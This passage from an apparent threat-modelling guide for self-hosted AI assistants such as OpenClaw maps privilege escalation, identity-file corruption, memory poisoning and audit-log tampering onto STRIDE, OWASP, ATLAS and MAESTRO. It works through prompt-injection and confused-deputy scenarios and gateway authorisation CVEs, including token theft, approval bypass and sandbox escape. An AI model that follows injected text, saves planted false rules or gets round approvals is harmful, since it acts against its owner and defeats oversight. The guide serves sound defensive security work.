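# Threat categories for a self-hosted AI assistant: privilege escalation, identity corruption, memory poisoning and audit log tampering

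## What a self-hosted AI assistant consists of and where attackers reach it

A self-hosted AI assistant is an AI agent whose program and saved files are on a machine its user controls. The language model behind it can run on that machine or on a provider's servers. Unlike a plain chatbot, the assistant can run commands, edit files, browse the web and send messages with its owner's access. It also keeps a persona and a memory between conversations. The operator is the person who installs the assistant and has the right to administer it. For a personal assistant, the operator is usually the owner.

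OpenClaw is the best-known self-hosted AI assistant. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot, a weekend project for giving a computer instructions from a phone. *ASTELD*, a comparison of agent platforms (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), reports that by late April 2026 OpenClaw had more than 360,000 stars on GitHub and over three million monthly users.

Attackers threaten such an assistant in four main ways. Privilege escalation means gaining functions or access the operator did not grant, as when a guest in a group chat changes the assistant's settings. Identity corruption means making unauthorised changes to the files that set the assistant's persona, values, operating rules and description of its owner. Memory poisoning means placing false or malicious content in the assistant's memory to influence later sessions. Audit log tampering means deleting,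 altering, forging or suppressing the records of what the assistant did.

### How a message travels through OpenClaw

Suppose the owner asks the assistant on Telegram to find the plumber's invoice and report when payment is due. The message arrives at the gateway, which authenticates callers and passes messages and commands to the assistant. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes the gateway as a single long-running process that holds the connections to all the chat services. The owner's desktop app and command line connect to the same process. The gateway checks who sent the message. On most channels, a stranger who writes to the bot gets a pairing code instead of an answer, according to OpenClaw's *Security*.

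The gateway then assigns the message to a session, which is a conversation with its own history, using a key made up of the agent, the channel and the person at the other end. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the text that the model then reads consists of a base prompt, a description of the available skills, the assistant's own saved files and any settings for that run. A skill is an installable extension, made of instructions and often executable code, that gives the assistant a new ability.

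The model returns either an answer or a tool request, in this case for a search of the documents folder. OpenClaw carries out the request, and by default it runs commands directly on the host machine without asking the owner first. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes this default as intentional because the program is designed for a single trusted operator. OpenClaw then sends the search result back to the model, which may request another tool. This loop continues until the model produces an answer or the run reaches its time limit, which is 48 hours by default.

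The reply goes out through Telegram, and OpenClaw saves the conversation, including tool output, as a transcript in a database file on the same disk. The gateway also adds entries to an audit ledger. These show when a tool ran and how it ended, but leave out the prompt, the tool's arguments and its results. Entries about messages are off unless the operator turns them on. OpenClaw's *Audit history* warns against treating the ledger as proof of what happened, since a crash or an overfull queue can lose entries.

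### The files that make up the assistant

Much of what an owner would recognise as "their" assistant is stored in a handful of text files. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a research lab's account of the agents it runs, describes these files as a light framework that gives a language model a lasting identity, memory and abilities without hard-coding any of them. OpenClaw keeps most of these files in a folder called the workspace. The table follows the file map in OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* and the loading rules in OpenClaw's *Agent runtime*.

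| File or folder | What it holds | When it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and boundaries | Start of every session |
| IDENTITY.md | The assistant's name and style | Start of every session |
| USER.md | The owner's profile and preferences | Start of every session, up to 4,000 characters |
| AGENTS.md | Operating rules, including how to use memory | Start of every session |
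| MEMORY.md | Long-term facts and decisions | Start of the main private session, not group chats |
| memory/ | One log file per day | Today's and yesterday's at the start, older ones on demand |
| skills/ | Instructions and scripts for added abilities | As a list of available skills, with details when needed |
| openclaw.json | Settings, sometimes with access tokens | Not among the files placed in the prompt; the program reads it |

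The first four are the identity files. MEMORY.md and the daily logs form the memory store. These files and the configuration in openclaw.json make up the assistant's self-state, the saved files that shape its later behaviour. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on a live OpenClaw installation, divides the files slightly differently, into capability (the skills), identity (the four persona and rule files) and knowledge (MEMORY.md). It leaves out openclaw.json, which a threat model should include because it holds the rules on who may do what.

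The assistant writes to some of these files itself. It creates or updates IDENTITY.md during its first run and adds to its memory as it works. Wang and colleagues describe a loop in which the model reads its files, acts, changes the files, and reads the changed versions in a later session. This loop lets the assistant learn, for example, that its owner prefers short emails, but it also means that one bad write can affect every later session, even long after the attacker has gone. If someone deletes SOUL.md, OpenClaw puts a "missing file" marker in the prompt and keeps running.

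The workspace is only the default working folder. Unless the operator turns on a sandbox (an isolated environment for running tools), the assistant's tools can reach other parts of the disk, including the settings and credentials that OpenClaw stores outside the workspace. OpenClaw's documentation recommends a private backup of the workspace so that the owner can restore the assistant's "mind", and a separate backup for settings and sessions.

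### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text that the model receives as data but follows as an instruction. Suppose an owner asks the assistant to summarise a recipe, and the web page contains a line telling any AI reader to answer in rhyme. If the summary rhymes, the injection has worked. The survey *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes a more harmful version, in which hidden text on a page tells the assistant to disclose information from its context.

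The attack works because the model receives the owner's request and the page's contents in one stream of text, with no firm separation between instructions and data. An attacker therefore does not need permission to message the assistant. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* notes that search results, emails, attachments and pasted logs can all carry hostile instructions even if only the owner can message the assistant.

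Better models resist attacks more often. The same guide cites a 2026 public contest with 272,000 attacks across 41 scenarios, in which attackers succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded. The contest counted an attack only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user, so the figures exclude harmful actions that a user could have noticed. The guide also cites success rates above 80% against leading defences once human attackers adapt to them. A low attack success rate is a good reason to choose a model, but a poor reason to give it unrestricted access.

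A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. For example, a house guest might have no login for the smart lights but be able to message the owner's assistant. The guest claims that the owner wants the hall lamp on, and the assistant turns it on with the owner's login. The guest does this without breaking into anything or injecting hidden text. OpenClaw's developers call the underlying condition "delegated tool authority", meaning that everyone who can message an assistant with tools shares the use of those tools.

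Prompt injection is a common way to confuse the deputy. An advisory in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a case in OpenClaw versions before 2026.4.20. The program had a settings tool meant only for the owner, with a guard to stop the model from changing sensitive settings, but the guard missed several, including the sandbox policy and gateway authentication. Injected text could therefore lead the model to make lasting changes to those settings with the owner's authority. The advisory rates the flaw as medium severity because it did not let an outsider take over the gateway directly.

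### Five trust boundaries and the routes attackers take

A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one, and where the system should check them. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* lists five: channel access, session isolation, tool execution, external content and the supply chain.

Channel access covers whatever arrives at the gateway. Sender allowlists, pairing codes that expire after an hour, and tokens or passwords determine who gets through. An attacker might message a bot that is open to everyone, or connect to a gateway exposed to the internet. On an ordinary installation, the gateway accepts connections only from the same machine. In container images, it accepts connections from other machines by default, and the operator must set up authentication.

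Many operators have exposed their gateways to the internet, by mistake or by choice. Li and colleagues cite reports of about 500,000 internet-facing OpenClaw instances in late March 2026, more than 15,000 of them open to known flaws that let an outsider run code. The 500,000 figure is hard to reconcile with the roughly 220,000 deployed instances that *Your Agent, Their Asset* cites from another source. Exposure was still common enough that anyone writing a threat model cannot assume the gateway is private without checking.

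Session isolation separates the history and tool permissions of one conversation from those of another, but it gives little protection between people who distrust each other. The program uses the session key to route a message, and the key does not prove that the sender is allowed to see the session's contents. By default, an agent that has tools and no sandbox can also read and search every other session on the same gateway. The developers accept this because they assume each gateway serves one operator or one team whose members trust each other. Li and colleagues consider this assumption inconsistent with how people deploy the software.

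At the tool execution boundary, a request from the model becomes an action on a machine. Possible checks include a sandbox, a prompt asking the owner to approve a command, and a block on web requests to private network addresses. The documentation is inconsistent about whether the sandbox is on by default. The threat model's diagram marks it as the default, but OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* says that sandboxing is off by default, and the prompt injection guide calls it opt-in. An assessor should assume that it is off until `openclaw sandbox explain`, which prints the settings in force, shows otherwise.

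External content includes fetched pages, emails and automated notifications from other services. OpenClaw wraps this text in markers with a random element, which makes them hard for an outsider to forge, and adds a security notice for the model. It also removes special character sequences that some locally run models could mistake for the start of a new speaker's turn. The markers and notice only label the text, and the model must still act on the label. This is presumably why the developers rank the model last among their defences. They advise operators to decide who can talk to the assistant, then where it can act, and then to assume that someone will manipulate the model anyway.

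The supply chain boundary concerns skills, which users can download from ClawHub, a public marketplace. In February 2026 the firm Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 it examined, about 12%, and later reports raised the total to 1,184, according to Li and colleagues. One skill posed as a weather assistant and stole access keys. At that time publishers needed only a week-old GitHub account. ClawHub now requires the account to be 14 days old and scans submissions in several ways, so the 12% is not an estimate of today's rate.

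Scanning skills before installation does not remove the risk. According to OpenClaw's own threat model, new forms of disguised code can get past the pattern checks, and no sandbox separates an installed skill from the assistant's privileges. *Your Agent, Their Asset* points out that a skill's scripts can run on the host without the model ever inspecting the code, so a malicious skill does not have to fool the model.

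An intruder with direct access to the host, such as another user of an unlocked computer or malware that arrived by an unrelated route, can avoid all five boundaries. The intruder can edit SOUL.md directly, without sending a message or calling a tool. OpenClaw's developers tell operators to treat anyone who can modify the gateway's files as a trusted operator. This is a reasonable rule for deciding what counts as a bug in OpenClaw, but it also means that write access to one folder amounts to full control of the assistant.

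### What self-hosting changes

A company that hosts an assistant for its customers can employ people to look for odd activity, patch every copy at once, and keep logs on servers the assistant cannot reach. With a self-hosted assistant, the operator has to do all of this. The fix in version 2026.4.20, for instance, protects only operators who have installed it. If the model is remote, its provider sees the model's input and output but cannot see what a skill's script does on the operator's disk.

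The other difference is the user account. Li and colleagues found that OpenClaw's tools run with the full privileges of the account that started the program, typically the owner's main login. The same account usually owns the identity files, memory store, settings, transcripts and audit ledger. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* recommends file permissions that shut out every other account on the machine. Those permissions don't restrict the assistant or its skills, which run under the account that owns the files. OpenClaw's developers also suggest a dedicated account for the gateway on a shared machine. This can keep the assistant from reaching the owner's private documents, but its memory and logs would still belong to the account it runs under.

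Other self-hosted projects have much the same structure. *Which File Does What?*, from the AI company Nous Research, explains that the company's Hermes Agent also assembles its context from SOUL.md, AGENTS.md and saved memories when a session starts, and that it saves new memories itself. Nous Research says the agent also has a gateway for messaging services such as Telegram and Discord.

Missy, a smaller project for Linux, has stricter defaults than OpenClaw. The assistant cannot run shell commands, open files or contact outside hosts until the operator allows it, whereas OpenClaw runs commands without asking by default. Missy's *Threat Model* assumes a trusted operator but treats user prompts, file contents and tool outputs as potentially hostile. However, Missy also runs under a single user account and is not designed to defend against attacks by other processes on the same machine.

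## Choosing a set of threat categories

None of the main published schemes lists privilege escalation, identity corruption, memory poisoning and audit log tampering as four separate threats. Anyone writing a threat model for a self-hosted assistant therefore has to map these four to the categories that advisories and auditors use. This is worthwhile because standard categories lead to known defences, and going through a standard list can reveal an attack that the operator had not considered.

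Five schemes matter most for an assistant such as OpenClaw. They classify threats by different criteria, so a label from one scheme seldom has an exact match in another. STRIDE sorts threats by the kind of violation. Two OWASP lists cover threats and risks particular to AI agents. MITRE ATLAS sorts threats by the attacker's aim and method, and MAESTRO sorts them by the part of the system under attack.

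### STRIDE: the kind of violation

STRIDE is Microsoft's scheme, named with an acronym of its six categories. Spoofing means pretending to be someone or something else. Tampering means changing data or code without permission. Repudiation means doing something and then denying it when nobody can prove otherwise. Information disclosure means exposing data to people who should not see it, and denial of service means making a system slow or unavailable for its legitimate users. Elevation of privilege means gaining abilities without authorisation. Adam Shostack, who helped Microsoft's teams with threat modelling, included in this last category both the classic case of a stranger running commands over the internet and that of a limited user becoming an administrator.

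*Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, pairs each category with the security property it breaks. For example, tampering breaks integrity and elevation of privilege breaks authorisation. According to Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* (2007), each category also has its own possible defences, so an analyst who has categorised a threat should know how to deal with it. An operator can counter tampering by letting only administrators write to a file, or by having the program check data as it reads it. Microsoft recommends countering repudiation with strong authentication and secure logs and audit records.

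These defences can themselves cause harm. In an early beta of Windows Vista, a check correctly detected a corrupted setting, and the computer's audio service then failed to start. An operator who makes an assistant refuse to start whenever SOUL.md has changed takes a similar risk.

Analysts usually apply STRIDE to a diagram that divides the system into external entities, processes, data stores and data flows, and go through the categories that apply to each. In OpenClaw, the owner and a stranger on Telegram are external entities, the gateway is a process, and a Telegram message on its way to the gateway is a data flow. SOUL.md, MEMORY.md and the audit ledger are data stores. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling* rules out elevation of privilege for data stores because a file only holds data and has no privileges of its own.

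That rule is awkward for a self-hosted assistant, because editing openclaw.json or AGENTS.md can change what somebody can do. Bishop Fox argues in *Taking MAESTRO in STRIDE* that STRIDE fails for AI agents because an agent is a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at the same time. This seems too strong, since an analyst can record two linked threats: tampering with the file and elevation of privilege in the process that reads it. Microsoft never presented the categories as exclusive, and the 2007 post warns that they overlap a great deal.

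A more serious limit is that STRIDE does not describe how an attack on an AI agent proceeds. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends STRIDE mainly for novices, who might otherwise forget a whole class of threat, and warns that it can miss design flaws that only someone thinking like an attacker would find.

### OWASP: threats particular to agents

OWASP is a non-profit organisation that publishes free guidance on software security. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) reached version 1.1 in December 2025 and describes 17 threats, numbered T1 to T17. It leaves general software flaws to other OWASP guides.

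Readers find the relevant entries by answering six questions: whether the agent works out its own steps, relies on stored memory, acts through tools, relies on authentication, needs human involvement, and works with other agents. The operator of a single personal assistant can skip most of the entries under the last question.

Three of OWASP's entries relate directly to the four threats. T1, Memory Poisoning, covers false or malicious data in an agent's memory. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker keeps repeating a false pricing rule until a travel-booking agent records chartered flights as free. T1 also includes the short-term memory of a single conversation, so it is slightly broader than lasting changes to the memory store. T3, Privilege Compromise, covers attackers who exploit weak permission management, often through inherited roles or wrong settings. T8, Repudiation & Untraceability,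 covers actions that nobody can trace because of insufficient logging or transparency.

The shorter OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications lists the most critical risks, numbered ASI01 to ASI10. OWASP (2025) published it on 9 December 2025 and still presents that edition as current. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario connect many of the entries to known attacks. They illustrate ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning, with an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini.

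*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) illustrates ASI03, Identity & Privilege Abuse, with a coding assistant that holds a powerful access token for GitHub, a site for storing code. The token leaks to a less privileged agent during a handover. An attacker then sends that agent a request, and the agent uses the token to make a private code repository public. None of the ten entries is about logs, although Sotiropoulos recommends logging everything as a defence.

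OWASP's labels change between editions. Sotiropoulos's slides still include the draft name for ASI06, "Memory & Context Injection", and the 17-threat document refers throughout to OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language models, which OWASP has since replaced with a 2026 edition. A threat model should therefore give the number, name and edition of any category it cites.

### MITRE ATLAS: the attacker's aim and method

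MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In ATLAS, a tactic is an attacker's goal at some stage of an attack, such as getting in, staying in or stealing data, and a technique is a way of achieving that goal. MITRE and the security company Zenity added 14 techniques and sub-techniques for AI agents.

The technique closest to memory poisoning is AML.T0080, AI Agent Context Poisoning. According to MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, an attacker persistently changes an agent's behaviour by manipulating the context its model uses. Of the two sub-techniques, Thread uses earlier messages in the same conversation, and Memory (AML.T0080.000) carries the change into future sessions. MITRE's *Memory* explains that an attacker can plant a memory through prompt injection because users control the memory through normal conversation.

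MITRE's AML.T0081, *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, covers changes to an agent's configuration files. These include changes to tool settings, security controls and the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation.

MITRE (2026) applied the catalogue to OpenClaw in February 2026. It classified context poisoning under the tactic Persistence, Modify AI Agent Configuration under Defense Evasion, and Escape to Host under Privilege Escalation. In Escape to Host, the agent's commands run outside the container meant to hold them. MITRE listed six mitigations for context poisoning, including memory hardening and separating the agent's components. For the other two techniques, it wrote only "Still Under Investigation". The table therefore included identity corruption, as Modify AI Agent Configuration, but listed no defence against it.

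### MAESTRO: the part of the system

MAESTRO, which the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA, an industry body) published in February 2025, divides an agent system into seven layers:

1. foundation models
2. data operations
3. agent frameworks
4. deployment and infrastructure
5. evaluation and observability
6. security and compliance
7. the agent ecosystem

The analyst lists the threats in each layer and then considers how the layers interact. In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, Huang (2025) presents this as a way to fill gaps in older methods and says that STRIDE leaves out data poisoning. The criticism is only partly fair. STRIDE covers poisoned data as a form of tampering, but it does not help an analyst work out what the data will do to a model.

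A year later, *OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026) applied the seven layers to OpenClaw's code. Each threat has an identifier and a severity rating, and most have the path of the relevant file. Audit Log Tampering has its own entry in layer 5 (EO-004, medium). Huang's stated reason is that attackers can modify locally stored logs that lack integrity protection. Layer 2 contains Vector Store Poisoning (DO-005, high), and layer 3 contains Sandbox Escape (AF-005, high) and Elevated Mode Exploitation (AF-004, critical), which concerns a command that unlocks restricted tools.

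The LM-005 entry covers leaks of the contents of SOUL.md and AGENTS.md, but not changes to them. Huang's account of existing safeguards also needs checking against the installed version. Huang writes that OpenClaw logs all tool calls with full parameters, but according to OpenClaw's documentation, the audit ledger omits the arguments.

### The four threats in each scheme

The table gives the closest category in each scheme. "Nearest" marks a match made by judgement because the scheme has no entry for the threat itself. The MAESTRO codes come from Huang's analysis of OpenClaw.

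| Threat | STRIDE | OWASP threats, v1.1 | OWASP Top 10 | MITRE ATLAS | MAESTRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege escalation | Elevation of privilege | T3 Privilege Compromise | ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | Privilege Escalation (a tactic), including Escape to Host | Layer 3: AF-004 and AF-005 |
| Identity corruption | Tampering | Nearest: T6 Intent Breaking & Goal Manipulation | Nearest: ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | AML.T0081 Modify AI Agent Configuration | Nearest: Agent Goal Manipulation, layer 7 of the general framework |
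| Memory poisoning | Tampering | T1 Memory Poisoning | ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | AML.T0080 AI Agent Context Poisoning; AML.T0080.000 Memory | Layer 2: DO-005 |
| Audit log tampering | Tampering by its means, Repudiation by its effect | Nearest: T8 Repudiation & Untraceability | No entry | No entry in MITRE's OpenClaw table | Layer 5: EO-004 |

### Where the categories do not fit

Whether an attack counts as privilege escalation depends on whose privileges the analyst considers. OWASP has a separate threat, T2 Tool Misuse, for attackers who trick an agent into harmful actions within its authorised permissions. OpenClaw's tools already have the owner's full rights, so a group-chat guest who gets the assistant to change its settings gives it no new rights. This is tool misuse if judged by the assistant's permissions, but privilege escalation if judged by the guest's, because the guest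 obtained a function that the operator had not granted. The guest's permissions are the better measure for a threat model, since otherwise no attack on an assistant with unlimited access could count as escalation.

The word "identity" makes identity corruption easy to confuse with two OWASP categories. T9, Identity Spoofing & Impersonation, covers attackers who pass for a user or an agent, or who steal the account an organisation has given its agent. ASI03 also concerns credentials, along with inherited authority. Identity corruption changes the rules by which the assistant uses its credentials, but leaves the credentials themselves alone. The repairs differ too, because cancelling a stolen access token ends the impersonation but doesn't fix an altered SOUL.md, and restoring SOUL.md from a backup doesn't cancel a stolen token.

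T6 is closer because it covers attacks that redirect an agent's objectives. However, T6 also includes a single hijacked request that has no effect after the conversation ends, while identity corruption always involves a saved file. If the change arrives with a malicious skill, T17, Supply Chain Compromise, also applies. OWASP's most useful advice for identity files is to keep prompts and memory definitions under version control and peer review. This advice is in the playbook for T17 and tool security, so a reader who looked up only T6 would miss it.

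AML.T0081, MITRE's *AI Agent Configuration*, is the best match for identity corruption in any of the five schemes. It counts system prompts and behavioural settings as configuration, and OpenClaw builds its prompt partly from the identity files. But the technique also covers an attacker who switches off the approval prompt for dangerous commands, so a finding with this label should name the file that changed. For OpenClaw, MITRE chose the tactic Defense Evasion, which suits the disabled approval prompt better than a rewritten persona, because a rewritten persona mainly gives the attacker lasting influence. The study *Your Agent, Their Asset* avoids the problem by giving identity its own category.

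Audit log tampering fits two STRIDE categories, tampering and repudiation, and Microsoft's writers have not treated it consistently. Hernan and colleagues list tampering, information disclosure and denial of service as the threats to data stores. The later Microsoft post adds repudiation, because attackers target stored logs so that they can deny their actions, for example by flooding a log with entries. The same post notes that logs are almost always the defence against repudiation, so an attack on the log also weakens the means of proving what happened.

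*Threat Modeling*, a lecture from RIT, treats repudiation as a violation of integrity that is "not exactly a tampering threat", and gives access control as the defence against tampering and a reliable history as the defence against repudiation. An operator needs both, because strict file permissions make the log harder to alter, but if someone gets past them, only an intact record elsewhere will show what happened.

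Shostack disliked the term "repudiation" and asked readers of Microsoft's security blog for a word beginning with R that would suggest logging and auditability. Auditability is the more useful idea for a personal assistant, because an owner who finds an unexpected payment wants to know whether it came from a forgotten request, a false memory in the assistant or an intruder. Repudiation is less relevant because the owner is usually not lying about having requested the payment.

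OWASP's T8 can include deliberate tampering with logs, although its short definition attributes the threat to insufficient logging. The longer text describes an attacker who manipulates a financial system's records so that unauthorised transactions are missing or incomplete, and its recommended defences include cryptographic logging and immutable audit trails. An assessor who reads only the summary table could miss this, confirm that logging is on and mark the threat as dealt with.

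Memory poisoning has a clear entry in both OWASP lists and in ATLAS. OWASP's documents treat the false memory itself as the threat, while ATLAS treats it as a way of persisting, one step in a longer attack, so the analyst has to look for what came before and after. ATLAS also assumes an attacker, so its label does not apply when the assistant invents a fact, saves it and keeps relying on it, even though the owner may have to correct the same file. OWASP's T5, Cascading Hallucination Attacks, at least describes how such errors build up in memory.

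### One false memory under five schemes

Suppose an owner asks the assistant to summarise a web page about office furniture. Hidden text on the page leads the assistant to save to MEMORY.md a false rule that invoices from a certain supplier need no confirmation. A week later, an invoice from that supplier arrives by email, and the assistant pays it.

Under STRIDE, the saved rule is tampering with a data store, and the payment is elevation of privilege, since whoever wrote the page had no authority to order it. These categories identify which properties failed, but they don't show that the assistant wrote the false rule itself, with permission to write to that file. The operator would therefore have to restrict the assistant's own access or check what it saves, rather than rely on shutting out other accounts.

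An analyst working from OWASP's longer list would choose T1 for the false rule and probably add T6 for the hidden text and T2 for the payment. T1 leads to suitable defences: checking new memories before saving them, recording their sources, and keeping snapshots to restore an earlier state. The labels leave out the order of events and the week between the page and the payment. In the Top 10, the event falls under ASI06, and the moment when the page redirected the assistant falls under ASI01. These categories are enough to show a manager or client that the problem is recognised, but they are too general for choosing a fix.

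ATLAS shows the order of events most clearly. Indirect prompt injection comes first, under Execution, followed by AML.T0080.000 under Persistence. An investigator who knows this sequence will search for a source older than the invoice email. According to MITRE's OpenClaw analysis, the attack was easier because OpenClaw stored web content, the owner's commands and skill output in memory in the same way, with no trust levels or expiry dates. The payment has no obvious row in MITRE's table, where the only entry under Impact is data destruction.

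MAESTRO splits the event across several layers. The false rule belongs to data operations, the payment belongs to agent frameworks, and the lack of any alarm matches EO-002, Huang's layer 5 entry for missing anomaly detection. This split is useful when different people look after different components, but on a single owner's machine it can make one attack look like three unrelated defects. The match with DO-005 is also loose. That entry concerns vector stores, databases that retrieve passages by similarity of meaning, and one of Huang's suggested defences is to ignore marginally relevant passages. OpenClaw loads MEMORY.md without such a search, so a relevance threshold would not keep the false rule out.

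If the assistant had saved the rule in AGENTS.md instead, the STRIDE category would be the same, but the ATLAS technique would be AML.T0081 and the attack would count as identity corruption. The rule would also reach the model in group chats.

### When to sort by asset, action or consequence

OWASP chose not to follow any single methodology in its threat document, for three reasons. Established methods such as STRIDE and PASTA (a seven-stage method based on simulating attacks) were designed around traditional software flaws and need extending for AI. MAESTRO extends STRIDE, but it also covers ordinary application and machine-learning threats, and OWASP wanted to focus on agents. OWASP also thought that methodologies can put off newcomers trying to understand unfamiliar threats. It advises practitioners to choose a method that suits their organisation and to take note of MAESTRO's additions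 for agents.

This is sensible advice, and Microsoft's writers came to much the same view long before AI agents. Hernan and colleagues wrote, "Anyone who tells you his method is the only right one is mistaken," and added that there was no well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model. Microsoft's *Security Briefs* bases the choice on the purpose, for example whether the process should be fast or deep, and complete or easy to use.

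Sorting threats by asset is the most practical approach for a first threat model of a self-hosted assistant. The operator can list the identity files, the memory store, the settings, the logs and the gateway, and go through the STRIDE categories for each. Most defences, such as a backup of SOUL.md or a second copy of the log, also protect a particular asset. Three of the four threats are already named after what an attacker changes. Privilege escalation is named after a result, and it can make the other three possible.

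Sorting by the attacker's action is better for testing and monitoring, because testers need to know what to attempt and investigators need to know which event normally comes before another. ATLAS suits both purposes, and its identifiers make incidents easier to compare. An asset list is a poor guide here because the same prompt injection can reach several files.

Consequences matter most when the operator decides what to repair first. A false memory about the owner's favourite tea and a false memory about payment approval have the same T1 label and the same ATLAS identifier, but only the one about payment approval can cost the owner money. The categories in the five schemes don't separate the two. Huang's severity ratings help somewhat, but they apply to OpenClaw in general and don't reflect what a particular owner has connected to it.

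The written record of a threat can include all three. Microsoft currently recommends describing the attacker, the conditions the attack needs, what the attacker does, and the consequences for assets and users. For the furniture page, the attacker is the page's author. The attack needs an assistant that can save memories without review and make payments without approval. The author plants a false payment rule, and the owner loses money. From this description, an operator can see at least two places to intervene, which the label "T1" alone would not reveal. The labels and their editions are still worth including for anyone who needs to look up the threat elsewhere.

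## Checking who can reach admin functions

To check for privilege escalation, a reviewer lists the functions that only an administrator should be able to use, lists everyone and everything that can call them, and tests whether the program enforces the permission at the moment it acts. The last step takes the most care because in many of OpenClaw's published flaws, the program did check, but it checked too early, left a second route unchecked, or trusted information from the caller without verifying it.

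### Admin functions and their callers

The functions to list are pairing devices, widening a device's permissions, approving commands, changing settings and installing skills. Pairing registers a phone, browser or computer with the gateway so it can reconnect later. A paired device that runs commands for the gateway is called a node. Approving a command means agreeing to something the assistant has asked to run.

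OpenClaw attaches permissions called scopes to each connection. For example, `operator.read` covers viewing status and logs, `operator.write` covers sending messages and using tools, and `operator.admin` includes every other scope. The table follows OpenClaw's *Operator scopes*, except for the last row, which follows an older OpenClaw security guide.

| Admin function | What the caller needs | Further condition |
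|---|---|---|
| Pairing a device that will control the gateway | `operator.pairing` | Without `operator.admin`, an approver can pass on only scopes the approver already holds, and a paired device can approve only its own entry |
| Approving the commands a node offers | `operator.pairing`, plus `operator.write` for ordinary commands or `operator.admin` for system commands | The gateway works out the requirement from the node's own list of commands |
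| Widening a paired device's permissions | As for pairing | The gateway checks the person's role again after the approval, before it releases the new token |
| Approving commands | `operator.approvals` | High-risk approvals need `operator.admin` |
| Changing settings | `operator.admin` | The same rule applies to settings commands typed into a chat |
| Installing skills | Write access to the skill folders | OpenClaw can pick up a changed skill file in the middle of a session |

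The conditions in the right-hand column are easy to overlook. A paired tablet that holds `operator.pairing` but not `operator.admin` may call the approval function for its own entry, but it must not be able to approve another tablet or make itself an administrator. A reviewer who tests only whether the tablet can call the approval function will not find out whether those limits are enforced.

The list of callers should include the owner's browser and command line, paired phones, scripts, everyone who can message the assistant, and the model itself, which OpenClaw's developers do not treat as trusted. Callers that hold the gateway's shared token or password need particular attention because OpenClaw treats them as trusted operators. On several web interfaces, it grants them the full default set of scopes even if they ask for fewer, so a script that only fetches conversation history may have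 far more access than its author intended.

According to OpenClaw's *Identity and roles*, the gateway determines the required scope from the details of each request and refuses any function that the developers haven't assigned a scope. This is a good default because forgotten functions stay blocked. However, the same page gives a total of eight scopes, while *Operator scopes* lists ten, so the reviewer should build the list from the installed version.

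### Flaws in the gateway's checks

In May 2026 the security company Cyera disclosed four OpenClaw flaws under the name "Claw Chain". One of them, publicly catalogued as CVE-2026-44118, concerned tools reserved for the owner. When a program on the same machine called such a tool, OpenClaw relied on a flag, `senderIsOwner`, to decide whether the caller was acting for the owner. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the caller controlled this flag and that OpenClaw did not compare it with the authenticated session. OSV's *CVE-2026-44118* (2026) confirms that a local program without owner status could pose as the owner. The developers now issue separate tokens to owners and non-owners, and the gateway uses only the token to determine whether a caller is acting for the owner.

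CVE-2026-25253 let an attacker steal the gateway's token with one click on a malicious link. OpenClaw's browser control page accepted a gateway address from the link, connected to it without checking it, and sent the stored token along, according to OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026). Gateways kept off the internet and listening only to their own machine were vulnerable too, because the victim's browser opened the connection from inside, according to GitLab's advisory database.

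MITRE catalogues this flaw as case AML.CS0050. In its account, the researcher modified the assistant's configuration and escaped the sandbox. An attacker with the same access could turn off the request for the owner's confirmation and run commands on the host. The full attack took milliseconds, so an owner who noticed something odd about the page could not have stopped it in time.

OSV's *CVE-2026-28473* (2026) records one of several ways command approvals have failed. A caller with `operator.write` could approve waiting commands by typing a chat command. The direct route to the approval function required `operator.approvals`, but the chat command sent the request through an internal client with higher privileges, and nothing checked that route. The gateway was the confused deputy. A reviewer therefore has to list every route to a function, including those through chat.

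OSV's *GHSA-6x2m-hqfw-hvpj* (2026) describes another flaw, in which approvals were not tied to a particular machine. If an owner approved a clean-up command for a spare laptop, a caller could reuse the approval on the owner's main computer, as long as both were nodes of the same gateway. The advisory rates the flaw medium severity.

OpenClaw versions before 2026.6.5 had a related bypass. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.6.5 Authorization Bypass via Node Exec Approvals* reports that less trusted callers could exceed their approved permissions by exploiting differences between the gateway's environment and the node's. A command approved in one environment can behave differently in the other.

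NixOS, a Linux distribution that packages OpenClaw, lists several more flaws of this type in its security tracker. One let callers bypass the role checks on device pairing, and another let them bypass the patterns that decide which commands may run. In a third, one way of starting the assistant could ignore the operator's list of permitted tools. All three are now fixed, but they suggest that OpenClaw's permission rules were soundly designed before the code enforced them properly.

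The guard against the model itself also needed a second repair. The fix in version 2026.4.20, described earlier, protected several more settings that a manipulated model could change. But the developers kept the list of forbidden settings by hand, and the program gained new settings faster than the list grew. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) lists affected settings for running commands, forwarding credentials and indexing memory, and notes that the changes could survive a restart. In version 2026.4.23, the developers reversed the rule so that the model may change only a few named settings, and the gateway rejects changes to any others.

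### Escapes from the sandbox

In a sandbox escape, the attacker already controls something inside the isolated environment, perhaps a command the assistant ran, and wants to reach the machine outside.

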